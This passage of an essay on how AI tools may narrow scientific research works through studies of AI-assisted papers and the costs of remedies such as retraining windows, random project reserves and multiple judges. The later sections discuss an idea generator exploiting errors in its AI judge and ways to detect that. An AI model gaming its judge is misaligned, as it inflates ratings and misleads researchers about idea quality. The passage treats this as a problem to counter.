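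Batches of AI papers spanned 4.63% less than batches of other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences studied and in more than 70% of their subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues read this as a sign that researchers concentrate on popular results without building on one another's work.

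The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers. It doesn't measure how the range of science as a whole has changed. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and adding a narrow group of papers to a broad one needn't make the whole narrower. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, which may bring them closer together in such a space even when their subjects differ. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of the period they studied also came before chatbots, when scientists used AI mainly to analyse data, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when AI recommends the topics.

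The explanation matters more for research taste than the percentage. How much AI researchers used was related to the availability of data on their topic, but almost unrelated to the topic's popularity, early impact or funding. In *Uuring*, an Estonian news report from ERR Novaator, co-author Evans describes a loop in which popular problems lead scientists to build huge datasets, which make AI easy to use and draw in still more researchers. A model trained on research outcomes would also lean towards the fields that already produce the most data, because those fields would give it the most outcomes to learn from.

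In Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, a neuroscientist blames universities and funders rather than AI, arguing that they already reward quick, safe papers and that AI helps scientists produce more of them. Even if that is right, a model trained on those papers would still be learning from quick, safe work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that AI has drawn attention to neglected areas in some settings. It also describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which weak AI encourages familiar work by making it easier, while sufficiently capable AI pushes scientists towards more novel questions. If those models are right, a narrowing caused by older tools might not continue.

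AI may also be changing the published record. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) examined 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science and found that the share reporting only statistically significant results rose in both fields after ChatGPT's release. If that continues, a model trained on the literature will have even fewer failures to learn from.

### What the remedies cost

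Anyone who retrains a model often to keep up with a changing field must still decide how many old results to keep. Suppose a laboratory produces 1,000 results a year, each doubling of the data adds one point of accuracy, and each extra year of average age lowers accuracy by one point. Keeping eight years of results instead of one adds three points for quantity, but it raises the average age from half a year to four years, which subtracts 3.5 points. The best choice is to keep three years, which adds about 1.6 points and subtracts one. If each year of average age lowered accuracy by only half a point, the best choice would be six years. Retraining also doesn't correct for the influence of the model's own advice, and it may settle on a self-fulfilling forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), an overview of research on this problem, describes methods that slow retraining down to prevent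 large jumps, and warns that some stabilising methods may favour models that receive less varied data.

The surest way to stop a generator from exploiting its judge is to test some of the generator's latest ideas, including those the judge rates highest, and train the judge on the results. At the $2,700 per idea that Si, Hashimoto and Yang paid, testing 100 ideas after each round of training would cost $270,000. These tests would also compete with other work. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, scientists report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses as AI speeds up other parts of their work.

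A laboratory can also reserve some projects for ideas its model wouldn't choose. Suppose it runs 100 projects a year, and the model's choices succeed 30% of the time while randomly chosen ideas succeed 10% of the time. Reserving ten projects for random ideas would mean two fewer successes a year on average. The laboratory would need about 100 random projects before a change and another 100 after it, or ten years of each, to notice that their success rate had doubled to 20%. For small computing experiments, the same check might take a few days.

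Using several judges makes errors harder to exploit. If one judge rates 100 equally good ideas, the top-rated idea will be overrated by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations of the judge's error. Averaging the ratings of five equally reliable judges reduces this to about 1.1 if their errors are independent, but only to about 1.9 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Judges trained on the same citations would share most of their mistakes, so the developer needs to train them on different outcomes, such as citations, measured results and replications, and pay for each kind of label. Averaging also penalises an idea that one judge correctly rates highly and the other four underrate, so the laboratory might let each judge choose a few projects on its own.
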